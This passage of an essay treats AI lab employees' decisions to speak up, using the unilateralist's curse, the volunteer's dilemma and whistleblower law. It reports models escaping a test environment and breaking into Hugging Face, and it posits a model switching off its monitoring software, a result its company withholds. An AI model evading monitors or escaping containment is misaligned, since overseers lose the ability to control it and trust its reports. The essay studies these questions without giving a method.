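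The list had 1,134 signatories in a copy saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count from the first evening, which put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, and many who hadn't signed may not have heard of the statement yet, so the figures don't show that most employees disagreed with it.

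Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement was still "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi replied that the statement was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is.

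Drafting a joint letter is a spoiler case. Anyone whose signature the organisers badly want can insist on removing a sentence, so the final text tends to contain only what the most reluctant of these people will accept. A joint letter therefore probably understates how worried its typical signatory is, while a resignation statement probably overstates how worried the typical employee is.

Employees can also learn from a joint letter what people at rival companies think. Earlier in 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees alleged in a joint letter that the US government was pressing AI companies one at a time to give up ethical limits on military work. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. Sharing views in this way applies the deliberation rule across companies.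 Szilard's group needed something similar in 1939, when the French doubted that anyone else would keep to a pact.

"Pacing the Frontier" reached a politician within a week. On 4 August, congressman Josh Gottheimer declared his support and called for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). By contrast, Burja and Lerangis, in the study that Langosco summarises, think there is a good chance that Szilard's petition of July 1945 never reached Truman.

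### Reasons to keep quiet

Employees have strong reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to whether speaking would do good. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

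One of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, had nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity when he left. He risked losing it by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) tells his story as part of an argument for stronger laws. It also describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor most of her former colleagues can tell which account is true, but those colleagues still have to decide whether to object to the next launch.

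Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" (267) withheld their names. This is striking because the statement made a mild request and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, though some signatories may simply value privacy.

People also stay silent because they expect somebody else to speak. Suppose N employees all agree that a regulator should hear about a problem, and one report is enough. Whoever reports it pays a personal cost c, and each of them values the result at b. If each of them stays silent with probability q, then:

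1. A person who reports gets b − c for certain.
2. A person who stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 also stay silent, which is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average.
3. The two are equal when q^(N−1) = c/b. At that point nobody can do better by changing only his own behaviour.
4. The chance that all N stay silent is then (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If an employee's loss from reporting is half the benefit, the regulator hears nothing 25 per cent of the time with two witnesses, 46 per cent with ten, and close to 50 per cent with a very large number. Game theorists call this the *volunteer's dilemma*. Extra people make action less likely here, but more likely in the unilateralist's curse. This is because these employees agree about what ought to happen, but each would rather someone else took the loss. In the curse, people disagree about what ought to happen and lose nothing by acting.

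In most real cases, employees disagree and also stand to lose something by acting. We can compare the two effects by treating the potential loss as a threshold, so that an employee acts only if his estimate of the benefit is high enough to outweigh it. Suppose money and fear together lead every employee to act only if his estimate is at least 2, measured as before in units of a typical error.

| Situation | Best threshold | What happens if everyone uses a threshold of 2 |
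|---|---|---|
| Five people could report a safety problem | About 1.1 | A report worth +1 happens 58% of the time, instead of 95% |
| 2,000 people could release a technical secret | About 3.4 | Someone carries out a release worth −1 about 93% of the time |

When only a few people know about a problem and speaking up has serious personal consequences, the ordinary pressures of the job are more than enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. An employee in that position who reads about the curse and becomes even more hesitant is making things worse. When many people know the secret, the same pressures are far too weak, and an employee needs a good deal of extra restraint.

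Fear and money are also poor ways to set a threshold because they least deter people who are already rich or completely certain of being right, whether or not those people have good judgement. Equity may also give everyone at a company a reason to believe its products are safe. If it does, their errors won't average out to zero, and even a vote of the whole staff will be biased towards judging the products safe.

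### The employer is one of several

An employee who leaves a decision to the company has dealt with the curse only inside the company. Laboratories face the same problem with one another, since any of them can release a dangerous system that affects everyone.

Good procedures inside each laboratory reduce this problem but don't remove it, as with the countries that each held their own vote on cooling the planet. Every employee may behave impeccably, but the most optimistic laboratory still decides for everybody. If five laboratories each let five well-informed experts vote on releasing a system that is actually worth −1, and their errors are independent, at least one laboratory will approve it about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if each laboratory's chief executive decides alone.

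Slowing down is a spoiler case, because a single company can keep the race going by refusing to slow down. "Pacing the Frontier" says that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. Nolan reports that experts think no laboratory can credibly slow down on its own without losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories want a neutral body to check that they all follow the same rules. thezvi noticed that one large developer, Elon Musk's xAI, was missing from the list of signatories. Such an absence would matter much more in an actual slowdown.

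Part of the problem is a race between laboratories rather than a unilateralist's curse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. Better information would not end such a race, because a laboratory that knows exactly how dangerous its system is may still trust its rivals even less than it trusts itself.

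Deferring to a company fails because too many companies can each decide for everybody. Employees who rely on their own judgment instead make this problem worse, because there are far more employees than companies. Releasing technical secrets also makes it worse, because it allows more organisations to build the same system. If five laboratories become ten, the chance that at least one chief executive wrongly releases a system worth −1 rises from 58 to 82 per cent.

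A body with authority over all the laboratories helps because only its decision counts. A regulator can also compare what different companies have found, which no employee can do. The two-level problem is therefore a good reason to take concerns to an official outside the company who can act on them, rather than to leak them. It also gives employees a reason to ask for rules that bind the whole industry, since persuading only the most careful laboratory to stop may only give the lead to a less careful one.

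One government can approve what the others have banned, which is why the signatories asked for an international effort. In the meantime, some politicians want the companies to coordinate by themselves. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, warned that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust problems, because the law normally forbids competitors from agreeing on how fast to develop their products.

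### How far the atomic comparison goes

Several writers have applied the story of the atomic scientists to AI researchers. Langosco thinks the failures of Szilard and Bohr show that it isn't enough for many researchers at leading laboratories to take the danger seriously. Those who do must also be able to make the crucial decisions, such as whether to use a hundred times as much computing power on a model that seems safe.

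Burja and Lerangis's stronger conclusion, that only the decision-maker has reliable influence, would be terrible advice for somebody with access to model weights, since acting on it is more or less what Hall did. The July statement also counts against the conclusion. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, can slow the company down whenever he likes, but he still signed a request for government help, presumably because deciding for one company doesn't settle what the others do.

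Ramiro, the commenter on Langosco's post, gave examples of experts who did better than Bohr and Szilard, including the scientists at Asilomar and those behind the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. He also suggested, as a "dismal hypothesis", that people may need to see a disaster like Hiroshima before they take a danger seriously. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, which partly fits his hypothesis, but a statement with more than a thousand signatures probably took longer than a week to organise.

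The differences between the two cases also matter. Ord wrote in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war and that the new technologies were not weapons, so he hoped there would be no arms race like the one over the bomb. He also expected companies to do much of the work that governments had done in the 1940s. He was right about the companies, but his hope about the race now looks doubtful. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, describes a "deadly race" towards AI that improves itself, and compares the point of no return to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

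For an employee, the most important difference from the atomic scientists' situation is that a company, not a government, keeps the secrets. In 1944 the American and British governments were hiding the bomb, so a physicist who disagreed with their policy could only appeal to those same governments or break the law. An AI researcher who thinks a company is hiding something can take it to a government that has a legitimate interest in knowing. That option makes lone disclosure to the world harder to justify, unless it does not work in practice.

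### Protection for people who report

As of December 2026, legal protection for AI employees who go to the authorities is still patchy. The best-known protection is in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects people who disclose a safety risk only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who finds a serious problem may not know whether it could cause that much harm.

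*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also left the law covering fewer people than its supporters originally wanted. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may not qualify. The law does require the largest developers to give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

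Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. An employee still needs a breach to report, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so hiding a bad test result might be a breach.

The US Congress has been considering a broader rule, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. It would cover warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health and safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees could take these warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.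 Grassley argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from coming forward, and 22 groups wrote in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The bill has not passed. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

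Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to rework the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on the most powerful AI systems. The original version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The new version would override only weaker state laws and require companies to report more safety incidents.

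Sayidali and colleagues give an example of the gap in American law. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had realised in advance that a model might escape from its test environment and had warned a government body. The employee would have been doing almost exactly what the argument about the curse recommends, by taking the evidence to someone who could check it and leaving the decision to them.

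Grassley's bill would not pay people for reporting, unlike the American programme for securities fraud. That is probably an advantage here. A reward would help with the volunteer's dilemma, but it would also attract people who care more about the money than about whether the report is right.

### A withheld safety finding

Suppose an employee on a laboratory's testing team knows of a test showing that a new model can sometimes switch off the software that monitors it. The company will release the model and its safety report in three weeks, and the draft report leaves the result out. Ten people, including her, know about the test, and she believes managers are withholding the result. She could raise it inside the company, report it to a regulator, or post the whole test online, including how the model switched off the software.

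The deliberation rule is the easiest to follow, because the other nine already know and she reveals nothing by talking to them. She should start with whoever left the result out. The test may have been faulty, or the company may have fixed the problem or already told the government. If she gets no good answer, she has learned something about the company as well as the model. She also needs to set a deadline, since the company can keep a discussion going until it has released the model.

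Under the discount rule, she compares the strength of her case with how wrong she could be. For ten people the best threshold is about 1.5, so posting the test would need an expected benefit about one and a half times the size of a typical error. If posting it would really cause a loss the size of one typical error, and all ten act on their own estimates, someone will post it 82 per cent of the time. If they instead report to a regulator who checks the evidence and judges as well as one of them, the chance of a mistaken intervention falls to 13 per cent. She therefore needs much less confidence to report the result than to post it.

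Under the institution rule, she reports to the company's own channel and then to a public authority. If the company dismisses her concern, she should still go to the authority, because the company is one of several and its managers have an interest in the launch. She would be wise to get legal advice first on whether the law protects her. In California, that may depend on her job description and on how much damage the model could do.

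She could also ask the ten to vote. If most of them opposed posting the test, the vote rule would require her not to post it. It is less clear that she should let them stop her from telling a regulator, who will make up his own mind. Some of the ten may have helped to leave the result out, and all of them may own shares in the company, so a vote against reporting could reflect their interests more than the evidence.

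If an employee can't safely ask the people whom the model could affect, she has to imagine how they would vote, and the result depends on what she proposes to disclose. Most would probably want a regulator to know that the model can switch off its monitor. Far fewer would want instructions for making other models do the same. She would be cheating if she took their imagined approval of the report as permission to post everything.

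The arbitrary decider is the least attractive rule here, but it has some use. The ten could agree to let one of them who had no part in writing the safety report decide whether to report the result, perhaps choosing that person by lot. This would also solve the volunteer's dilemma, because everyone would know whose job it was to speak. It would fail if that person's manager wanted the result kept quiet.

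All six rules allow her to object, but none gives her a good reason to post the method. Her choice is hardest if the company ignores her and the regulator can't act or never replies. She might then consider telling a legislator or a journalist that the result exists. The curse applies more strongly to this step, because she can't take it back and nine other people could do the same. One practical safeguard is to go ahead only if at least two colleagues who have seen the evidence agree with her. If disclosure is worth −1, requiring three of the ten people to agree cuts the chance of a mistake from 82 per cent to 20 per cent, and if it is worth +1, they will still almost always go ahead. She should leave out how the model switched the monitor off, because nobody needs that detail to ask the company why its report didn't mention the test.
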